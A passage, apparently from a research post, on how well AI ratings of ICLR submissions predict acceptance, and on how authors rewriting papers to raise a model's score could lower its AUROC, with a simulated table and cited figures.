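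Combining all the human and AI ratings raised the AUROC to 0.88. Area chairs could see the AI ratings and may have taken them into account, so the increase doesn't prove that the AI ratings added knowledge about the papers.

### When authors write for the model

Researchers presumably wrote most of the papers in these tests for human reviewers. In such papers, good presentation tends to accompany good research, so a model can use it as a clue to quality, much as length alone predicts some of ICLR's decisions. If a model's score helped decide which papers were accepted, authors would have a reason to add whatever raises the score, even if it didn't improve the research. Presentation would then be a less reliable clue, even for the same model that had done well in the retrospective test.

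How far the AUROC falls depends on who does the rewriting. Suppose a model starts with Claude's AUROC of 0.71. Its scores for strong papers and for weak papers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and a rewrite adds 0.45 points to a paper's score.

| Who rewrites their paper | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nobody, or everybody | 0.71 |
| Half of all authors, whatever the quality of their paper | 0.71 |
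| 20% of authors with strong papers, 80% of those with weak ones | 0.64 |
| Only authors with weak papers | 0.59 |

If everyone rewrites their papers with AI and every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the conference only has to raise its cut-off. Even uneven use does little harm if it is unrelated to quality. Rewriting does more harm when researchers with weak papers do it more often, and they may well do so. Sharma and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in 6.2% of the papers that a reviewer had rated 3 or lower, and in 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher.

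Weak papers could also gain more than strong ones from each rewrite. Confident wording doesn't seem to have this effect, since Claude's preference for it was about as strong for accepted papers as for rejected ones. An invented experiment might, because it supplies what a weak paper lacks. Authors could also ask for many rewrites and submit the highest-scoring one, which would probably add more than the 0.45 points from a single attempt.

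*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) examines what acceptance still certifies once AI makes papers easy to produce. It uses 150,634 ICLR reviews from 2024 to 2026, in which human reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution separately. Estimates based on ratings and those based on acceptances moved in opposite directions between 2024 and 2025, so one of the paper's main predictions went untested.

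Some authors may already be writing for models. Emi thinks most authors probably ask a model for a review before they submit. If so, the ICLR 2026 results already include part of the effect. To measure the rest, researchers would need papers whose authors knew a model would score them, and verdicts from human reviewers who had not seen the scores.
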